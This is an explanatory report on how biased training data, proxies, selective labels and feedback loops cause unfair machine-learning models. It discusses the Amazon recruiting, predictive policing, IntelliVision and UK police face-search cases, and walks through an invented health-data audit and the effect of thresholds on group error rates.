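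Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example of a model that learned from a company's hiring history. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on interviews with five people who knew the project. Starting in 2014, an Amazon team built software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models, each for a particular job or location, on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

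By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software treated men and women differently for technical jobs. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers made the models neutral to particular terms but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't separate men from women in other ways. The software also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

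Amazon's models may have copied the company's past preference for men, as is usually assumed, but this well-known case is limited evidence of that. Reuters did not report exactly which label the models learned to predict, and the scarcity of women's CVs may have caused some of the trouble. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, suggest that a model may also favor one gender when its labels are fair. If the data leaves out something relevant to the job that is more common among men or women, the model may use gendered words as a substitute for it.

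Isley and colleagues studied biased labels by creating them. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then raised the men's scores by an average of *b* points, lowered the women's by the same amount, and trained models on the altered scores.

The models had no gender variable. Their main input was an embedding, a list of about 1,000 numbers that a language model produced from each applicant's CV, essays, references and transcripts. To measure the bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar details, then compared the scores. The average gap in favour of the male version was approximately

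gap = baseline gap + 2*b* × 0.91

The baseline gap is the gap that a model trained on the unaltered scores would show. The term 2*b* is the advantage the researchers gave men. The 0.91 measures how clearly the embeddings revealed gender. It would be 0 if the two versions looked equally male and 1 if they were perfectly distinguishable.

The baseline gap was −0.64, so a model trained on the real scores slightly favoured women, though the estimate was imprecise. With *b* at 1, the gap becomes −0.64 + 1.82, or about 1.2 points in favour of the male version of the same application. With *b* at 2.5, almost no women remained among the top-ranked 20%. The real scores of this group also fell, because less qualified men replaced better qualified women.

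The baseline result supports the alternative explanation of the Amazon case. Isley and colleagues found no significant gender difference in the real scores after accounting for applicants' qualifications, yet a model trained on those scores still treated the male and female versions differently.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the harm from biased labels with the harm from missing records. Using seven datasets, they either removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They did not change the test data. For four of their comparisons, the table shows how many percentage points higher the false negative rate was for the disadvantaged group. The last column is the AUROC of a model that predicts people's group from the other variables, where 0.5 is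 no better than chance.

| Dataset | Original data | 80% of group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed | AUROC for guessing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 3 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |

Removing most of the group made little difference in these datasets, but removing every woman from the income data raised the gap from 8 points to 21. Changing a fifth of the women's positive labels did as much damage as removing them all from the data.

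Ceccon and colleagues argue that when a group's labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. Their evidence is thin. When 20% of positive labels were changed, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs.

### Why deleting race or sex often fails

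In Ceccon and colleagues' table, biased labels did the most harm where the other variables were proxies for a person's group, meaning the group could be inferred from them.

Suppose 60% of applicants with a certain income repay their loans in both groups, but branch managers wrongly marked a fifth of group B's good customers as bad. The recorded repayment rate is then 60% for group A and 48% for group B. The lender deletes the group variable and approves anyone with a predicted chance of repaying above 50%. If postcode reveals each applicant's group, the model learns the two rates anyway, so the lender approves group A and refuses group B. If nothing reveals the group and the groups are equally large, the model predicts 54% for everyone and the lender approves them all.

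But hiding the group doesn't correct the labels. If the managers had marked half of group B's good customers as bad, the prediction for everyone would be 45% and the lender would refuse both groups. Ceccon and colleagues saw a similar effect in the employment data, where proxies were weak. Changing the disadvantaged group's labels raised the false negative rate for both groups, so the gap between them grew only a little.

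Removing the proxies as well is hard when the data is detailed. After Isley and colleagues replaced names, pronouns and other signs of gender in the applications with neutral wording, a model could still tell men from women with an AUROC of 0.81, down from 0.996. Subtle patterns across a whole application can reveal gender even when no single word does.

Two stronger methods also had problems. One adjusts the embeddings mathematically until they carry no information about gender. This pushes the model towards selecting men and women at equal rates, which is unfair to whichever group has the better applicants. The other scores the male and female versions of each application and averages the two. This guarantees that changing the gender can't change the score, but it made the model select fewer women. Averaging removed the original model's slight preference for women, which had made up for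 relevant qualifications that the embeddings didn't capture.

Isley and colleagues had more success when they chose the inputs deliberately. They worked with the admissions staff to list 396 things that officers look for, such as particular courses, grades and work experience, and had a language model score each application on them. A model trained on these scores showed almost no difference between the male and female versions. It was less accurate than the embedding model at predicting the biased label but more accurate at predicting the real scores. A university that had only the biased label to test against would have chosen the worse model.

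The method depends on the bias being unrelated to the listed qualifications. When the researchers instead gave extra points to people with degrees in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men, the quality of the selected class fell as the bonus grew, because degree subject was one of those qualifications. The experiment also covered only one master's programme and used biases the researchers had invented.

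Removing race from the data doesn't fix a badly chosen prediction target. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied never used race, but it still scored Black patients too low for how sick they were because it predicted costs rather than illness.

### Outcomes for accepted people only

Repayment records exist only for approved borrowers, and a court can learn whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call such outcomes "selective labels". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies in which tests on approved borrowers misrepresented how accurate and fair a credit model was for all applicants.

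The invented lender described earlier had 100 applicants from each group and wrongly refused 20% of the deserving applicants in group A and 36% in group B. If it checks only the people it approved, it finds 48 good customers from group A and 32 from group B. Because it approved all of them, the false negative rate seems to be 0% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a company that compares false negative rates only among people it accepted will always find a gap of zero, however large the real gap is.

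The lender could estimate what the refused applicants would have done, but the estimates can distort the comparison. Let the gap be the difference between the shares of each group that would repay. Then

estimated gap = true gap + (A's refusal rate × A's average error) − (B's refusal rate × B's average error)

where the error is the predicted repayment rate among refused applicants minus the actual one. In the example, 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, so the true gap is 10 points. The lender refused 40% of group A and 60% of group B, and in both groups 30% of the people it refused would have repaid.

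If the lender assumes that none of the refused applicants would have repaid, it underestimates their repayment rate by 30 points in each group. But that error applies to more people in group B, so the estimated gap is 10 − 12 + 18, or 16 points. If the lender assumes that refused applicants would repay as often as approved ones, 80% of the time, the estimated gap is 10 + 20 − 30, or zero. The first assumption exaggerates the difference between the groups and the second hides it, and the lender's own records can't show which is closer to the truth.

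Selective labels also let old mistakes persist. If a lender refuses everyone in group B who earns less than £30,000, it never gets a record of such a person repaying, so retraining the model each year won't correct the rule. To correct it, the lender has to approve some people it would normally turn down and accept that some of those loans will go bad. Valdrighi and colleagues designed an algorithm that encourages this exploration. In simulations based partly on real data, it was about as fair as an algorithm with access to every applicant's true outcome.

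### Predictions that shape the next records

Some models also change the population they score. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a single mathematical framework in which the current model both influences what future applicants are like and determines which of their outcomes the lender sees. Policing is the most closely studied example of predictions feeding back into data.

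Predictive policing software uses crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they find there, and those records go back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two areas the crime happened in. Every day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

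The basic model assumes a case favorable to the police, in which officers have no prejudice and find crime in each area at its true rate. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to area A and an 11% chance in area B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52.4% of their time in area B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for the two areas, each area gets half the patrols, and area B accounts for 52.4% of the new records. But once area B has 52.4% of all the records, it gets 52.4% of the patrols, so it accounts for 54.8% of the next records.

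Area B's share of patrols keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it receives every patrol, although its crime rate is only one percentage point higher. If the two areas have identical crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on how many records each area had at the start, and the software never detects that the rates are equal.

The researchers then simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using police records and survey-based estimates of drug use. When they compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, one should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with 100%. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial program, and its predictions varied widely between runs without settling at the correct rate.

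Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to how often police visit an area. If officers spend 90% of their time in one of two areas, they discard 90% of the crime records from that area and 10% of those from the other. The remaining records then reflect differences in crime instead of differences in patrols. In simulations, this change moved the urns to the correct split. But the correction relies on officers finding crime at its true rate, and the researchers warn that it may fail if they don't.

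The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, they found that PredPol's method would target Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar. Critics objected that people don't always take drugs where they live, so the estimates of drug crime might be wrong. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum answered that the feedback does not depend on those estimates. Even a representative set of crime records becomes unrepresentative once police follow the predictions and record what they find.

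Evidence from real patrols is less clear. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders studied its use in Los Angeles and found that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. That comparison can't show whether feedback occurs, because both methods may send officers to the same over-policed places. Semsar, Waters and colleagues also point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) that the Los Angeles study did not examine the effects of long-term use.

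Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot spots policing, an older approach that uses simpler statistics to send officers to places with high recorded crime. Both produced feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some of the simulations, the excess patrols went to white neighbourhoods. A city can't assume that its feedback loop will run in the same direction as Oakland's, or that going back to an older method will stop it.

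## Which checks on the data would reveal these faults before training?

Most of these faults leave traces in the records, but an auditor can usually see them only by comparing the records with an outside source, such as a census, a second opinion or a medical examination. Few of the checks have an agreed pass mark, so before running them a company should decide what result would make it stop. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose a pass mark that its data already meets.

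In an invented example, a regional health service wants a model to pick out adults with diabetes who should see a foot specialist early, because diabetes can damage the nerves in the feet and lead to ulcers. The service has 20,000 records of past appointments, 14,000 from group A and 6,000 from group B. A nurse labelled each record "high risk" or "low risk" after reading the patient's notes.

### Whom the model will serve, and where the records came from

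The service first names the population the model will score, which is all 50,000 adults with diagnosed diabetes in the region, 35,000 in group A and 15,000 in group B. It also lists groups the model might serve badly, such as older people in group B and people who need an interpreter. To find such groups, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) suggests reading the research and consulting specialists and people with relevant experience. The paper presents 29 recommendations for health data, known as STANDING Together.

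Naming the population that the model will score catches a mismatch between the model's purpose and its data, such as a model for everyone with diabetes that learns only from hospital patients. A service that can't name this population, or has no figures for it, should stop because it has nothing to compare the records with. The check misses any group that nobody thought to list and, in this example, people with undiagnosed diabetes.

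The service then traces each source and finds that 12,000 records came from a hospital, 6,000 from family doctors and 2,000 from a drug trial. The hospital saw only patients referred by other doctors, and the trial excluded anyone who needed an interpreter. Alderman and colleagues warn that trial data can differ systematically from routine records, and that data from large urban hospitals may leave out people in remote areas. Merging sources can also cause problems, because hospitals and countries define ethnic groups differently.

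Tracing catches formal exclusions like the trial's. The service should stop if nobody can explain how a source selected its people, or if every source excluded a group that the model will serve. But tracing will miss the patients who stayed away because they couldn't afford the journey, since no written rule excluded them.

### Counting people instead of records

The dataset's 20,000 records describe 10,000 people, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. Group B is therefore 20% of the people in the dataset, but 30% of the population. A count of records would miss this gap, because people in group B have three records each on average, against 1.75 in group A, which raises group B's share of the records to 30%.

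Several records from one patient provide much less information about a group than the same number of records from different patients. They can also make the test unreliable. If developers randomly assign 70% of the records to training and the rest to testing, a patient with three records has a 63% chance of appearing in both sets. The model may then score well by recognising patients it has already seen. Developers can avoid this by keeping all of a person's records in the same set. If they can't tell which records belong to the same person, they should not proceed to training, because they can't know how many people the data covers or whether the test is fair. Even a data set with many different people may lack variety, since they may all come from one group.

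A company can also inflate its count of training examples by making altered copies of them. From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face-recognition software was used in home security products, advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and training on "millions of faces". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, challenged both claims in December 2024. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then created multiple variants of those images.

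The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support its claim to be free of bias. The company had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The public results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth.

Altered copies can help a model cope with changes in lighting or angle, but they don't add new people. Still, the case doesn't show that a shortage of people caused the unequal error rates. The FTC charged IntelliVision with deceptive advertising and gave no breakdown of the 100,000 people by group. IntelliVision settled, and the proposed order barred it from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or how well it works for different groups, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*. The FTC made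 the order final in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025).

### Comparing group shares and missing values

After counting people, the service can compare each group's share of the dataset with its share of the population. The table also shows how group B's share changes if developers discard everyone whose latest blood-sugar result is missing.

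| | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with diagnosed diabetes in the region | 35,000 | 15,000 | 30% |
| Records | 14,000 | 6,000 | 30% |
| Unique people | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| People with a blood-sugar result | 7,600 | 1,500 | 16% |

A fall from 30% to 20% is a reason to look for more people from group B, but it needn't stop the project, because the experiments on balance showed that a group's share sometimes makes little difference to its error rate. The shortage of people over 70 in group B is more worrying. They make up 9% of the population but only 1.5% of the dataset, or 150 people, and the nurses labelled just 12 of them high risk. That is too few to train or test the model on, so the service should not use it for older people in group B until it has more of their records.

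Comparing group shares can't show whether the records are accurate or whether the people in the dataset are typical of their group. The comparison also requires knowing everyone's group. Alderman and colleagues recommend reporting how many people a dataset lists as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say".

The overall rate of missing values can hide a large difference between groups. Blood-sugar results are missing for 9% of all patients, but for 5% of group A and 25% of group B. Developers usually either delete incomplete records, which cuts group B's share of the data to 16%, or fill the gaps with an estimate. If they use the average, 500 people in group B will all have the same result, however ill they are.

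The service should find out why the results are missing before it chooses a remedy. For example, poorer patients may be less able to travel to appointments, so the people without results could be sicker than the rest. If the gap is large and unexplained, and the variable matters, the service should follow up a sample of the patients without results before training. The check will miss false values, such as a standard figure that a clerk typed in to complete the form.

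### Checking the labels and the target

To check the nurses' labels, the service picks 200 patients at random from each group. Two outside foot specialists relabel them from the same notes, without seeing the original label or, as far as possible, the patient's group. A third specialist settles disagreements. If the first two disagree often, the definition of "high risk" is probably too vague for a model to learn.

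The service then invites the same 400 people to an examination, where a nurse tests the feeling in their feet. This measures the same thing without depending on the notes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' rating: high risk | 50 | 60 |
| Of these, nurses' label was "low risk" | 5 (10%) | 18 (30%) |
| Specialists' rating: low risk | 150 | 140 |
| Of these, nurses' label was "high risk" | 6 (4%) | 6 (4%) |
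| Of these, examination found nerve damage | 12 (8%) | 28 (20%) |

The specialists and nurses agreed about 365 of the 400 patients overall, or 91%, but the nurses missed 30% of the high-risk patients in group B and only 10% in group A. That difference is too large to be due to chance. A model trained on these labels would learn to repeat it, so the service should not train on them.

Replacing the nurses' labels with the specialists' would help, but not enough. Among patients the specialists rated low risk, the examination found nerve damage in 20% of group B and 8% of group A. Perhaps group B had shorter appointments, so the notes left out more of their symptoms. Relabelling from the same notes can't recover symptoms that nobody recorded, so it can't replace a second measure such as the examination.

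The general test is whether people from different groups with the same label value are equally ill. If they aren't, the company should choose a different label before training. This comparison would have exposed the fault in the health algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness. Alderman and colleagues list cost as a label at high risk of bias, along with labels that depend on one person's discretion.

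The second measure may be biased too. Alderman and colleagues point to pulse oximeters, fingertip devices that measure oxygen in the blood and overestimate it in people with darker skin. A company that checked doctors' ratings against oximeter readings could find close agreement and still underestimate illness in those patients. The best second measure has errors with different causes from the first measure's. Attendance also matters, because in practice the people with the thinnest notes might be the ones who stay away, whereas all 400 people in the example came to the examination.

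### Trying to guess each person's group

To find proxies, the service removes the group column and trains a small model to predict each patient's group from the remaining inputs. Its AUROC is 0.91, far better than chance. Removing the name of the patient's usual clinic lowers this to 0.78, and removing postcode as well lowers it to 0.62. Clinic and postcode are therefore strong proxies for group, so deleting the group column would not prevent a model trained on the other inputs from inferring group.

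A high AUROC alone isn't enough to stop a release, because a proxy may also carry useful medical information. The danger comes from combining strong proxies with biased labels, as this dataset does. The service should remove clinic and postcode unless it can explain what they add to a prediction of foot disease. Alderman and colleagues likewise recommend that developers report and justify indirect uses of characteristics such as race, and give insurance status as an example of a variable that can act as a proxy for race.

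The check can't show whether the finished model will use a proxy, or whether doing so would be harmful. A low AUROC also doesn't mean the data is free of faults, since the target may still be badly chosen.

The results also suggest that the service should first change the target, perhaps to the result of the foot examination, and then recruit more people from group B to be examined. Collecting more records from group B before changing the target would add more labels with the same fault.

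### How much datasets' documentation reveals

Companies often train on data that someone else collected, so they depend on what the collector wrote down. In 2021 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet covers why and how people created the dataset, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. The original proposal had 57 questions (*CroissantMiner*, 2026). A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a similar document for a finished model. It describes the model's intended uses and limitations and reports its performance, ideally for each group.

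Dataset documentation often leaves out the parts that would help an auditor most. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and data, in March 2023. Only 30.9% had any text in their dataset card, the site's version of a datasheet, although those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

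Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text. Length is a crude measure because a few sentences may be enough to warn users of a serious fault. When people wrote this section, it averaged 98 words, so those who considered these issues usually had something to report.

Model cards have similar gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automated tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. It found information about datasets for 39% of them, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. The true figures could be higher, because the tool may have missed information that a human reader would find. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60 of 100 model cards mentioned bias and fairness, though often superficially.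 None of these studies covers the private records of lenders, employers or hospitals.

Newer tools make documentation easier to search. More than 700,000 datasets now have descriptions in Croissant, a format that software can read, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires it for dataset submissions, according to *CroissantMiner*. But documentation can be complete and accurate without revealing faults in the data. The invented health service could truthfully write that group B supplies 30% of its 20,000 records, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the nurses missed so many of group B's high-risk patients.

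### What the standards require

Standards could require companies to run the checks as well as fill in the forms, but so far they leave much of this to the company. In July 2026 NIST published a voluntary draft standard, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), with templates for describing datasets and models. The basic dataset template requires only information that identifies the dataset. Information about what the data contains and how people built it is "recommended", and evidence of its quality is "optional". Amironesei and Dunietz kept the basic template flexible so that it would suit any field, and others can write stricter versions for areas such as medicine.

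Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists two relevant international publications: the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) on treating unwanted bias. Part 3 of the 5259 series sets requirements for managing data quality but, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, doesn't define a detailed process, methods or metrics. A company could therefore have a sound system for managing data quality and still have to decide for itself how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

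Two European standards may be more specific. Both are meant to support the EU's AI Act and were still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that prEN 18284 will define ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. prEN 18283 covers how to assess and treat bias, including bias in the data, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*.

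Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlines a June 2025 draft of the dataset standard, which had separate sections on removing bias from raw data and from labels. This division is sensible because the two problems need different checks. After delays, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible for the standards, took special measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026.

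For health data, the STANDING Together recommendations cover nearly every check in the invented audit. Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who create datasets and 11 are for people who use them. They are based on a systematic review, three rounds of online voting and a two-day meeting, with contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. The first online round had 194 participants and the third had 71. Participants removed no items in the online rounds, but the 26 people at the meeting dropped three and added one.

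That process shows broad agreement about what to ask, but it doesn't show that asking reduces bias. The recommendations also concentrate on disclosure. For instance, they call for a description of who created the labels and which labels are at risk of bias, but not for independent people to relabel a sample. Alderman and colleagues say they intend the list to prompt investigation, not to serve as a checklist, and that an organisation that can't meet a recommendation should explain why.

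### A consented dataset for finding the causes of bias

Image data is harder to audit because photographs from the web rarely come with reliable information about the people in them, so researchers often guess each person's race or gender from the picture. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative built by Sony AI, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants consented to this use of their images, reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and can withdraw at any time without losing their payment.

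FHIBE is for testing models, not training them, but its detailed descriptions can help developers identify what their training data lacks. Three face-verification models, which judge whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to changes of hairstyle instead of just collecting more women's faces. Models that divide a face into parts were less accurate for older people, largely because they handled grey and white facial hair badly.

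The descriptions can also explain why two tests disagree. Models that detect people in images were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter skin on another dataset, FACET. For one of the models, accuracy depended heavily on how many points on the body were visible. Among the FHIBE images with many visible points, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. An auditor who had used only one of the datasets might have blamed skin tone and collected the wrong images.

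General-purpose models also showed bias. CLIP, which matches images with text, gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry when the researchers asked what crime a person had committed.

This kind of data is expensive. Sony AI paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, of which it kept about a third, and spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and a data platform. That comes to about $74 for each image it kept, not counting the time of the 25 staff who worked on the dataset. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting enough data this way to train the largest models is still too expensive.

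The people in FHIBE are also closer to the camera and more central in the frame than people in web images, which probably helps explain why many models do better on it. Dividing them by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, too few for firm conclusions about most of them. A diverse dataset also doesn't necessarily match a particular product's users. Africa accounts for 44.7% of FHIBE's images and Europe for 4.4%, so a company selling face-recognition locks in Germany would still need to compare those shares with its own customers.

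## Why does a good overall score hide failures for one group?

An overall score gives every person in the test the same weight, so the largest group mostly determines it. Suppose a company tests a model on 950 people from group A and 50 from group B. The model is wrong about 4% of group A, or 38 people, and 30% of group B, or 15 people. That makes 53 mistakes in 1,000, so the model's overall accuracy is 94.7%. If it were wrong about everyone in group B, its overall accuracy would still be 91.2%.

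Measuring error rates separately for each group, known as disaggregated evaluation, would reveal the problem at once. A sample of fifty people gives only a rough estimate of group B's error rate, but a gap of 26 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

### Test sets with the same gaps as the training data

A group that is scarce in the training data is usually scarce in the test set too, because both come from the same records. Suppose a model is accurate for 96% of group A and 70% of group B. If group B makes up 5% of the test set but 20% of the product's users, the model will score 94.7% on the test but about 90.8% in use. A company that has tested the groups separately can correct the total by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of users.

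Weighting can't make up for people who are missing from the test set. Suppose the company recruited all 50 members of group B from a university. The measured error rate for group B then describes students, and the model may do much worse on older people in the group. Splitting the results by group wouldn't reveal this, because the test set contains no older members of group B. The company would have to recruit new people who resemble its users.

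### Failures that single-attribute tests miss

A company can test by sex, then by ethnic group, and still miss a serious failure. In this invented example, each combination of sex and ethnic group contains 100 people.

| Error rate | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Women | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Both sexes | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both tests show a 10% error rate for every group they compare, although the model makes nine times as many mistakes on women in group A as on men in group A. Researchers call this problem "fairness gerrymandering".

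A good overall score can also hide failures that depend on the conditions in which people use a system. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested models that classify faces as male or female on three public collections of photographs. It combined characteristics such as race and age with lighting, image quality and accessories, then ranked the resulting groups by accuracy. Accuracy for the worst group was as much as 26 percentage points below the overall figure. Standard remedies, such as showing the model more examples from rare groups, narrowed some gaps, but none worked consistently across the collections and types of model.

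Searching many combinations will usually turn up a few bad results by chance. Aslam and colleagues reduced this risk by ignoring groups below a minimum size, but an auditor should still confirm the worst result on new photographs.

### How the threshold changes the disparity

The threshold at which a system acts can change both how large a disparity is and which group it harms. In a face search, police submit a photograph of an unknown person, and the software scores each photograph in a database by how similar it is. Those above the threshold become possible matches.

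The search can miss someone who is in the database, or it can return possible matches, all wrong, for someone who isn't. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that find the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return any possible match.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database, and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets. NPL searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

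With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people in the database (99.9%), and the success rate was almost identical for every group. This score alone gave no reason to suspect bias. But without a threshold the software always returns someone, so every search for a person who isn't in the database produces wrong matches. NPL therefore also measured false positives at five thresholds.

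| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

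At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate across all the volunteers was 2.7%, which hides the 5.5% rate for Black people. The 5.5% rate in turn hides the difference between Black women, at 9.9%, and Black men, at 0.4%.

When the threshold fell from 0.80 to 0.70, the false positive rate for Black people went from more than 100 times the rate for white people to about four times, but the difference between the two rates grew from about 5 percentage points to 39. Reporting only the ratio could make the lower threshold look fairer, so it is better to publish the rates themselves. The ratio at 0.80 is also unreliable, because white people had so few false positives that the standard error of their rate, a measure of its uncertainty, was as large as the rate.

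Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software still worked better for some groups than for others. At that threshold, it found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0% for white women, but NPL judged the differences in false positives too small to be statistically significant. NPL counts a system as equitable if its differences are not significant, so a test with too few people to confirm a real gap can make a system look equitable. The difference between Black and white women may be real.

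Rates in police work will differ from those in the test, partly because the police database is about 100 times larger. As a rough model, suppose the software has the same small chance, *m*, of wrongly matching the unknown person to each stranger in a database of *N* photographs. If the comparisons are independent,

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*

If the probability of a false match is one in ten million per comparison, the chance of at least one false match is 1.8% when searching 180,000 photographs and 85% when searching 19 million. A threshold that produces few false positives in a test can therefore produce many when the system is used on a larger database.

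### Face search on the Police National Database

British police have been able to search the database by face since 2013. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, upgraded the software in 2021. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test. Most of the pictures they submit come from sources such as security cameras, phones and social media.

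Soon after the upgrade, the Home Office's own tests in 2022 found that the new software returned seven times as many correct matches, but also that false positives were higher for women than men and that performance varied between racial groups (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian). The Home Office commissioned the NPL tests in winter 2023, ten years after the police began using face search.

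Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that NPL had found bias against women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of getting fewer leads. The council reversed its decision the following month, even though, according to its own documents, the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

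The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because it combines correct matches with false ones. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. The loss in real searches could be much larger, because blurred or badly lit pictures tend to get lower scores even when the match is right. To judge whether the change was worthwhile, the police needed to investigate a sample of the matches the higher threshold removed and count how many were correct.

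The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using, but the Home Office wrote that, at the police setting, the software found the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person was in the database. NPL measured 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85. The police setting must therefore have been lower, probably in the range where false positive rates differed significantly between groups.

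The public learned of the results in December 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had also only just found out. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO asked the Home Office for an urgent explanation.

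### Who appears in the false matches

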